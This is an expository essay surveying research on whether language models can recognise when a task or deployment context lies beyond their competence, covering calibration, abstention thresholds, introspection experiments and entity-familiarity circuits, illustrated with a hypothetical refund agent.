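# Can language models recognise when a deployment context has moved outside their competence?

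## What it means to recognise the limits of one's competence

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust its behaviour before release. People then use it in settings that the training covered well, settings that it covered badly, and settings that did not exist when the training ended. The text is fluent in all of them, so researchers ask whether any other signal in the model or its output distinguishes these settings, and whether that signal affects what the model does next.

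Suppose an online clothing shop in France gives a language model access to its order database and returns policy so that the model can settle refund claims. The model is then a tool-using agent. It writes a command, such as a database query, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the claim is closed. The agent settles nine in ten clothing claims correctly. Then the shop starts to sell hearing aids, which fall under rules that barely appear in the model's training data. A contractor replaces the order database with one whose fields mean different things. Parliament amends the consumer code some months after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. After these changes, the agent settles three in ten claims correctly.

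Competence is the agent's actual probability of success on a task in a given context, judged against the level that the use requires. Here it fell from 0.9 to 0.3, however confident the replies sounded. The cause was a context shift, which is a change in subject, tools or state of the world between training and use. Recognition is any signal in the agent's states, words or actions that tracks whether it is within its competence. This definition is deliberately wide. It includes a sentence admitting doubt, and a second database lookup that the agent makes only on claims it would otherwise get wrong. It also includes a pattern in the internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, even if the pattern has no effect on the reply. Researchers look for such patterns by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a property such as the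 likely correctness of an answer.

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the result would be unreliable, and escalation means passing the claim to a person or a more capable system. Researchers define abstention broadly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models decline, counts any response that refrains from a direct answer, including one that only adds caveats or points out what the question leaves open. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a scale from 0 to 1, with partial answers in the middle. Partial answers make sense in conversation, but less so for an agent that must either issue a refund or not. *Know Your Limits* also includes refusals on ethical grounds, which don't necessarily reflect a limit of competence, since a model that refuses to help with a burglary may be able to plan one.

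Recognising the limits of one's competence is different from abstaining. Psychologists divide metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking, into monitoring and control, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to language models. Suppose an agent processes claims for payment. If its activations distinguish good claims from bad ones but it pays them all, it has monitoring without control. If it declines to handle a random third of the claims, it abstains often, but not because it has recognised anything about them. Developers can try to connect monitoring to control through fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

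A model can also become more competent without getting better at recognising its limits. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this has usually happened in factual question-answering, where models without search tools now make fewer errors mostly because they store more facts, and much less because they have become better at telling which facts they lack.

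### Four situations that look alike

A customer's request can be unfamiliar to the agent, meaning that little in its training resembles it, or it can be beyond the agent's competence. It can also be unanswerable by anyone, as when a customer asks whether a coat will still be in fashion in 2040, or underspecified, as when a customer who bought two shirts asks for a refund on "the shirt". Advising the agent to be careful is too vague, because these cases call for different behaviour, and the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others.

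Engineers who build safety monitors for image classifiers have put much of their work into detecting "out-of-distribution" inputs, those unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong target. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and show that it includes some unfamiliar inputs and excludes some familiar ones. When they brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The photographs it classified with 80.4% accuracy were already unlike the training data, but a monitor that rejected them all would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also mislabels some ordinary photographs, and a monitor for unfamiliarity lets those through. One part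 of the analysis does not apply to language models. A classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" must fail on a frog, but a language model has no fixed list of outputs, so novelty alone never guarantees failure.

A capable model may well solve a logic puzzle written this morning with invented names and rules, even though every detail is unfamiliar. In a more extreme case, from research mathematics, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude had been asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and had failed but produced a new result along the way. Claude was at first sceptical of the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. The recommendation was sensible, but the scepticism was misplaced, and an agent that stopped whenever it met something new would have discarded the result.

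Conversely, a model may be familiar with a subject but lack a particular fact about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong, each with a wrong year. They note that large models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong, because it appears so often in the training data. But suppose that the name of Einstein's tailor is recorded only in a single letter in an archive. A model asked for that name almost certainly could not give it, even though Einstein's own name is among the most familiar there is. A familiarity signal, an internal state that marks a name as one often met in training, would wrongly suggest that the model could answer.

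Kalai and colleagues also give a simpler example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it wrongly answered 2 or 3. The word and the task are ordinary, but the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering, and it spells the word and counts correctly. The limit therefore depends on both the model and the task, and nobody can identify it from the question alone.

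Even the wording of a question can affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines knowledge of a fact using a set of equivalent questions. A model knows the fact robustly if it assigns the right answer a probability above some threshold under every phrasing tested, and knows it in a prompt-sensitive way if only some phrasings succeed. If every phrasing fails, the fact is unknown to that model, and if no human knows the answer either, it is unknown to all models. The prompt-sensitive category makes it hard to draw a sharp line around what a model "knows". Defining competence as a probability of success in a context handles this better, because the phrasing is part of the context.

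*AbstentionBench* distinguishes underspecified questions from questions nobody can answer by whether more detail would help. Suppose a dog owner says that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. Once the owner adds the dog's weight, a model can answer by multiplying. No added detail would settle which year the next financial crisis will occur, an example from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), which collected such questions from crowd workers. Models may handle one kind and fail on the other. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions without known answers but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

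Questions that nobody can answer now may also become answerable later. *UQ* (2025), a collection of unsolved questions from online forums, acknowledges that some of its questions may be open only because they had received little attention. Harder questions also get solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. A model that had learned in training to reply "nobody can prove this" would have been right only until that announcement.

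For an agent there is one more way to be stuck, which is to lack access. Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, sets out the possibilities with a small table of quarterly revenue, and makes each differ from the first by a slight edit:

- The user asks for net revenue in the second quarter. The table has it, and the agent should answer.
- The user asks for "revenue" in the second quarter. The table lists $120,000 gross and $95,000 net, and the agent should ask which.
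- The user wants the figure in the spreadsheet changed, and the agent has no editing access. It should request access.
- The user wants revenue for the fourth quarter, from the table alone, and the table ends at the third. The agent should decline.

In the last three cases, the agent is unlikely to complete the request as it stands. It therefore cannot use a single confidence score, however accurate, to decide whether to ask, request or decline. It needs some representation of why it would fail.

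### Calibration and discrimination

Much of the experimental work nevertheless concerns single numbers, which have two separate virtues that are easily confused. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities of success and observed success rates. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states the condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, the average distance between the two sides of that equation. Overconfidence is the amount by which average predicted success exceeds the actual rate, and agents tend to be quite overconfident when they forecast their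 own success.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks that succeed from those that fail. Researchers often measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return typed decisions, reports values between 0.80 and 0.96.

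A confidence signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues point out that if a model is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to distrust. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a similar problem in practice with probes trained to predict a rare kind of error about facts that change with time. The probes' scores mostly stayed near the low overall rate of the error, so their calibration error was below 0.02 but their AUROC ranged from only 0.47 to 0.66.

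A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If it assigns 0.99 confidence to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its confidence is far too high whenever it is wrong. This defect is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone who knows the outcomes can rescale the scores without changing their order, and in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* a rescaling of this type repaired the overall calibration of every version of one model family. No order-preserving adjustment can create discrimination that was missing. Rescaling also requires a sample of tasks with known outcomes, which nobody has just after a context shift.

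Calibration error alone can hide large differences between confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence a model states, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a reading from its internal states. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are statistically indistinguishable, but agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how far success rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall average. The comparison is rough because the pooled errors came from different question sets for each signal.

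Yona and colleagues estimated how many correct answers a model must withhold when it is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They found that AUROCs reported in the literature on factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards. The exact losses in these simulations depend on the shape of the score distributions, but weaker discrimination increases the loss whatever the shape.

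AUROC also has a weakness, because it partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Liu and colleagues describe a correction from psychology called the M-ratio, which divides the sensitivity of the confidence ratings by the sensitivity of the answers. They cite early work in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in opposite orders.

### When to act

How much confidence is enough depends on what failure costs. Let success bring a gain of 1, failure a loss of L, and abstention 0. An agent that acts with success probability p can expect

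p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero exactly when p(1 + L) > L, so the agent should act only if

p > L / (1 + L).

When a wrong refund does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9, and the agent only breaks even on its old clothing claims. Kalai and colleagues use the same relation to design exams for models, but they choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. They tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and they deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so abstaining is the best strategy below t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2 by mistake). Ordinary benchmarks deduct nothing for mistakes, so the threshold is zero and guessing is always worthwhile.

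Falling back is often worth something too, since a clerk can take the claim. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and falling back c, then acting is worth p, and the agent should act only if p > c. Both rules are special cases of one that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that read characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine should decide only if its probability of error is below (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_c is the cost of a correct decision, w_e of an error and w_r of declining to decide, in the notation of *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Setting these costs to −1, L and 0 gives the first rule, and setting them to −1, 0 and −c gives the second.

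These formulas assume that p is the true probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimates, as they always are in practice. But the agent's estimate only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so calibration errors matter only when they move the estimate across it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

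### Recognising a context and recognising a task

Suppose the refund agent receives ten claims before the shop's changes and ten after, with gain and loss both equal to 1. It would succeed on nine of the first ten and three of the second ten.

| What the agent does | Old context | New context |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every claim | 9 − 1 = +8 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Stops when it recognises the new context | +8 | 0 |
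| Acts only on the claims it can settle | +9 | +3 |

The middle row shows context-level recognition, in which the agent detects that conditions have changed and that its success rate is now below one half, so it acts on none of the claims. The bottom row shows task-level recognition, in which the agent identifies the three feasible claims among the ten. In the new context, moving from the first row to the second raises the score by four points, and moving to the third adds three more, so the cruder ability accounts for more than half of the gain. If a clerk is available, and a success is worth 1, a failure 0 and a handover 0.6, the agent scores 3 for acting on everything, 6 for handing everything over, and 7.2 for handing over only the seven claims that would fail.

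Perfect task-level recognition is hard to achieve. An agent that accepts all three feasible claims and three of the seven hopeless ones scores zero, the same as if it had stopped altogether. Stopping is not always right, though. If a failure lost only a quarter of what a success gains, the threshold would be 0.2 and the agent should continue in the new context, where it would score 3 − 1.75 = +1.25 by accepting all ten claims.

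Recognising that a deployment context is outside one's competence takes different evidence from recognising that a single task is. Guérin and colleagues note that "out of distribution" can be defined unambiguously as accuracy below a chosen threshold, but that it then becomes a property of a set of inputs, from which nothing definite follows about any single one. A context is such a set. A run of complaints, or a notice that the database has changed, can be evidence about the agent's success rate in that context, while a task-level signal has to come from the claim at hand. Some changes leave no trace in the agent's input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from aviation regulators that separates the two levels, with one monitor checking whether the aircraft is in the operating conditions its software was designed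 for and others estimating the uncertainty of each output.

Published scores often mix the levels. The agent succeeds on twelve of the twenty claims, so a constant confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but 0.3 too low in the old context and 0.3 too high in the new one. With a threshold of one half, the agent would act on every claim. If the agent instead reports 0.9 for every old claim and 0.3 for every new one, it is calibrated in both contexts. Its AUROC over the twenty claims is then 0.81, inside the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature, but within either context it is 0.5, which is chance. An experimenter who pools familiar and unfamiliar material can therefore report respectable discrimination for a model that recognises only which context a task came from.

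## Whether a model's account of its limits comes from self-inspection

Suppose the refund agent receives its first hearing-aid claim and replies that the case is beyond its competence. The reply is correct, but the agent could have arrived at it in three ways.

When a clothing shop's agent says it can't help with a claim about a hearing product, the reply could have come about in three ways. The first is self-inspection, in which the network searched for the relevant rule, the search failed, and a trace of that failure in the activations caused the reply. The second is inference from cues. The claim mentions an audiologist and a medical-device regulation, and any reader could guess from those words that a clothing shop's agent will struggle. The third is recitation. During training, the developers may have rewarded sentences like "I can't advise on medical products", and the word "hearing"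 is enough to trigger one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives a harmless example of recitation, in which a model can accurately describe itself as a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase, without examining itself.

People also rely on cues. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological work which found that people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from how familiar it feels rather than from access to the memory.

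All three routes can produce doubt about the hearing aid, but they make different predictions about other claims that a new context might bring.

| Claim | Recitation | Inference from cues | Self-inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid, strange to the agent and beyond it | Doubt, if the wording matches a trained phrase | Doubt | Doubt |
| Coat, described in dense legal jargon, which the agent can settle | Doubt, if the jargon matches one | Misplaced doubt | No doubt |
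| Coat under a supplier's warranty, worded like any other claim, whose terms the agent never learned | No doubt | No doubt | Doubt |

Reciting learned phrases about limits is the least likely to remain reliable when the context shifts, because developers can only reward phrases for situations they foresaw. Inferring limits from the apparent difficulty of a task works only to the extent that the new context looks as difficult as it is. Self-inspection should carry over best, because a failed search for an answer indicates a limit in any subject, but it works only if the failure leaves a trace in the model that influences the reply.

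### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching your own behaviour. To test a model for privileged access, researchers check whether it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model that has the same evidence about that behaviour. If it does, it must be using something that the evidence did not contain.

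Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Looking Inward* with models from OpenAI and Meta. They asked each model, for example, what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its answer against what it did when given the list. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

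Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is the stronger model and had trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, without telling it about the change, and its predictions about itself changed along with its behaviour.

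They suggest that the model simulates itself, computing the answer internally and then extracting the property it was asked about. However, the models struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and the training did not improve their performance on related tasks that require self-knowledge. A deployed agent would need the ability most on long or unfamiliar tasks. A model that can predict its answer also may not be able to tell whether that answer is correct. The refund agent might correctly predict that it would write "the customer has 30 days" and still not know that the correct period is 60.

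Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to the comparison. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their data and design, so each may predict itself better merely because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. A fair test needs a second model that is nearly identical to the first. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random seed used to start training.

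The researchers measured each model's preference between two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, both directly, as the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to them, and by asking it which was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model made no further difference. Even within a single model, the two measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

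Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Later studies are also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own behaviour helps an outside predictor more than another model's explanation does, even when that other model is stronger. However, the other models' explanations came from different model families, so the objection about resemblance applies here too.

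A report that sounds like self-inspection is sometimes inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When researchers asked a model to write a "crazy" sentence and then state its temperature, it generally reported a high one whatever the actual setting. A different model could infer the temperature from the same text just as well. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to the activations.

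### Choices in place of words

Language models are trained on text in which many people admit ignorance, so a model's own admissions are poor evidence of self-inspection. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a trial. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. A record of earlier questions shows how good the teammate is. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

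Ackerman first tested each model outside the game on 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He then checked whether the models delegated the questions they had failed, after controlling for features that might make a question look hard. These included subject, answer type, length, the share of non-letter characters, and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

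Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had failed, but the effect was small. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between success and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in decisions that the controls leave unexplained. Because past success is a noisy stand-in for an internal signal, Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options. With entropy, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

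The surface cues often mattered as much as the internal signal or more. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% were misleading. Several models, for example, tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on them. A plausible reason is that models learn from human writing what people find hard, but struggle with different things themselves. The letter count that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong would look easy to almost any reader.

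When models could either answer a question or hand it to a teammate, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above what the better member achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Some models, especially GPT-5, tended not to hand over questions even to a teammate with a perfect record. Their poor results may therefore reflect weak control more than weak monitoring.

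A second game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is shown an old question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and must give a different one without seeing the original. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answer in this game with how often they changed it when told only that the response had been lost in transmission. The best models made about half of the changes they should have. In the multiple-choice versions of both question sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase that could not be explained by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. The models that did well at this were not the ones that delegated best, so predicting one's own answer and judging one's chance of success look like separate skills.

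A model could still play these games by inference from cues rather than self-inspection. Ackerman could remove only the cues he thought to measure, and he acknowledges that others may remain. A second model playing the games from the same evidence would have been a stronger control.

In the knowledge-boundary task of *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers 453 expert-level questions. In a separate conversation, it sees each question again and says yes or no to whether it can solve it. The score is the percentage of questions for which the yes or no matches whether the model answered correctly. The scores, which appear to be for this task alone, run from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode. Two versions of GPT-5 with the same August 2025 release date scored 56.3 with reasoning and 32.8 without.

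Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2, which makes the scores look better than they are. Tossing a coin for the yes or no would match the outcome half the time, regardless of answer quality. Thirteen of the 18 models scored below 50, most likely because the questions were hard and the models said yes to many they had failed. The score also depends heavily on how often a model says no. A model that solves 35% of the questions would score 35 by always saying yes and 65 by always saying no, without recognising anything about a particular question in either case.

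### Injected concepts

These experiments observe a model's behaviour and try to rule out explanations other than self-inspection. Lindsey, at Anthropic, instead changed the model's internal state directly. He recorded its activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented that word. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered whether it detected an injected thought.

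At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it wrote anything about the concept, so it could not have noticed the change by reading its own output. Lindsey also checked that the patterns did not simply make the model say yes, by injecting them during unrelated questions whose usual answer was no.

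This is better evidence for self-inspection than a correct forecast, because the experimenter planted the internal state and the model's report depended on it. But the model failed in four trials out of five, even with a hint. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two responses in 50 suggested awareness of the injection, and a deployed agent won't be told which fault to look for. The ability also depends on training after pretraining. Lindsey found no net success in models that had only been pretrained, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise conclude that later training largely elicits the ability.

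Singh and colleagues interpret the result more modestly. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state is unusual in every trial with an injection, so a model that detected only unusual states would give the same reports. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to the activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying it, and that they make up common, concrete concepts such as "apple".

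A general alarm might help the refund agent, since a new product line or a strange database could set it off. But like the monitors that Guérin and colleagues criticised, it would raise false alarms and miss some failures. It could miss a wrong dissertation title, for example, because the model may be in an ordinary state, doing what it does when the title is right.

Lindsey doubts that models need introspection to judge their own competence, though he did not test whether they can judge it. He cites a case in which the mechanism that determined whether a model knew a name ran separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. A model could therefore say "I don't know this person" without any part of the network examining the facts it has stored.

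### Whether self-inspection is needed

It doesn't matter to the shop where the agent's doubt comes from. If inference from cues identifies the claims that will fail, it is as useful as self-inspection, with the advantage that a separate program can do it.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, provide evidence that a model has no special insight into whether it will answer correctly. They trained models to predict, from an exam question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. This comparison is weak evidence because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. They found stronger evidence with a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on records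 of eight models' past answers. When it judged Llama's answers, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence.

A model can base an account of its limits on its track record instead of self-inspection. Binder and colleagues discuss the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model had received many examples of its mistakes, another model could have drawn the same conclusion from them, so the statement would not demonstrate introspection. It would still be just as useful to someone who needs a multiplication done.

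But a track record is specific to its context. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictors transferred well to new models and less well to new sets of questions. On a new set, the predictor trained on eight models still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it had to be adjusted with outcomes for 5% of the questions before its accuracy and calibration matched those of a predictor trained on that set. The shop would not have those outcomes yet.

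The coat under an unfamiliar warranty is a harder test for inference. Suppose the shop has two suppliers with equally obscure names and equally ordinary warranties, and the agent's training data included the terms of only one. A reader could not tell from the claims which supplier's terms the agent had seen, so only self-inspection could distinguish the two cases, if anything can.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. Over whole datasets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The three models they studied succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so what made a question hard for one usually made it hard for another. When the researchers looked only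 at factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. The same restriction showed no advantage on mathematical questions.

This fits the warranty example. Whether a model has memorised a particular fact is partly private to that model, while any capable reader can see how hard a calculation is. The private signal was modest, though, and the probes predicted success much less well on these questions than on the full sets. A probe also reads the activations from outside, so it can find a trace that has no effect on what the model says or does.

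With the amended consumer code, the advantage shifts from self-inspection to inference. The claims look the same as they did last year, and the agent recalls the old refund period as readily as before, so self-inspection would find nothing wrong and the agent would carry on with full confidence. It could do better by inferring that the law may have changed, since the date on the claim falls well after its training cutoff.

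## Unfamiliar names and subjects

When the shop starts to sell hearing aids, the refund agent receives claims mentioning manufacturers, clinics and regulations that rarely or never appeared in its training data. A language model has no list of the names in its training data to check against, but researchers have found patterns in models' activations that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. These patterns influence whether a model answers.

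### How a network registers a name it does not know

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such patterns mainly in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs listed in the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. "Known" therefore means that the model can recall something about the name, not just that the name was common in its training data, though the two usually go together.

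To read the activations they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations at one point as a sum of patterns from a very large stock:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern (a "direction"), each a is the strength of that direction, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x closely and penalises it for every direction it uses, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. Researchers can check which inputs activate a particular direction.

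Ferrando and colleagues read the activations at the last token (chunk of text) of each name. They scored each direction by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. A direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked the directions by their lowest score across the four types of name, so that a direction that detected only famous films would not rank first. This gave them one direction for known names, and reversing the subtraction gave them one for unknown names. The known-name direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name direction was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, so the signal also responds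 to things that appeared after training, as long as their names are new.

To test whether these directions affected the model's behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, adding each direction to the activations while the model processed a question. The test questions were about unknown names, and the 2-billion-parameter model originally declined only some of them. With the unknown-name direction added, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, where it had previously declined to answer, but reduced refusals only slightly over the whole set of questions. Refusals fell much further when the researchers altered the network's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter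 Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the base model already had a sense of familiarity, a form of metacognitive monitoring, and that chat training added metacognitive control by connecting that sense to refusal.

The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Normally, early parts of the network gather a name into its last token. Later parts, called attention heads, then copy facts about the name from that token to the place where the answer begins. Adding the direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was a known one. The direction had less influence on the model's reports about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a certain player or song, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering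 changed its answer only slightly.

### Declining by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, researchers traced a fuller version of this mechanism in 2025. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model did not recognise. When the model merely continued a sentence about Batkin, as a pretrained model does, it filled in pickleball. This is a sensible guess, since sentences of that form nearly always end with a sport. When it answered a user's question in its role as an assistant, it apologised and declined. The researchers explained the difference by following the influence of features, which are directions much like those from a sparse autoencoder, through the network:

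1. The format of a conversation with a user activates a group of "can't answer" features. This happens whatever the question is, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen that inclination.
3. If the name is a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppress the other two groups.
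4. A parallel pathway has meanwhile been promoting the names of sports. Once nothing opposes it, the model answers "basketball".

With Batkin, the third step does not happen, so the model declines to answer. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by changing the activity of the features. When they boosted the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline a question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activity, so the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

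This default seems well designed because the model needs a positive reason to answer, but recognising a person counts as a reason even when the model lacks the particular fact, as with Einstein's tailor. When the researchers asked the same model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, weakly but enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined.

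A model can also recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. In a small replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering still worked on this wrong fact.

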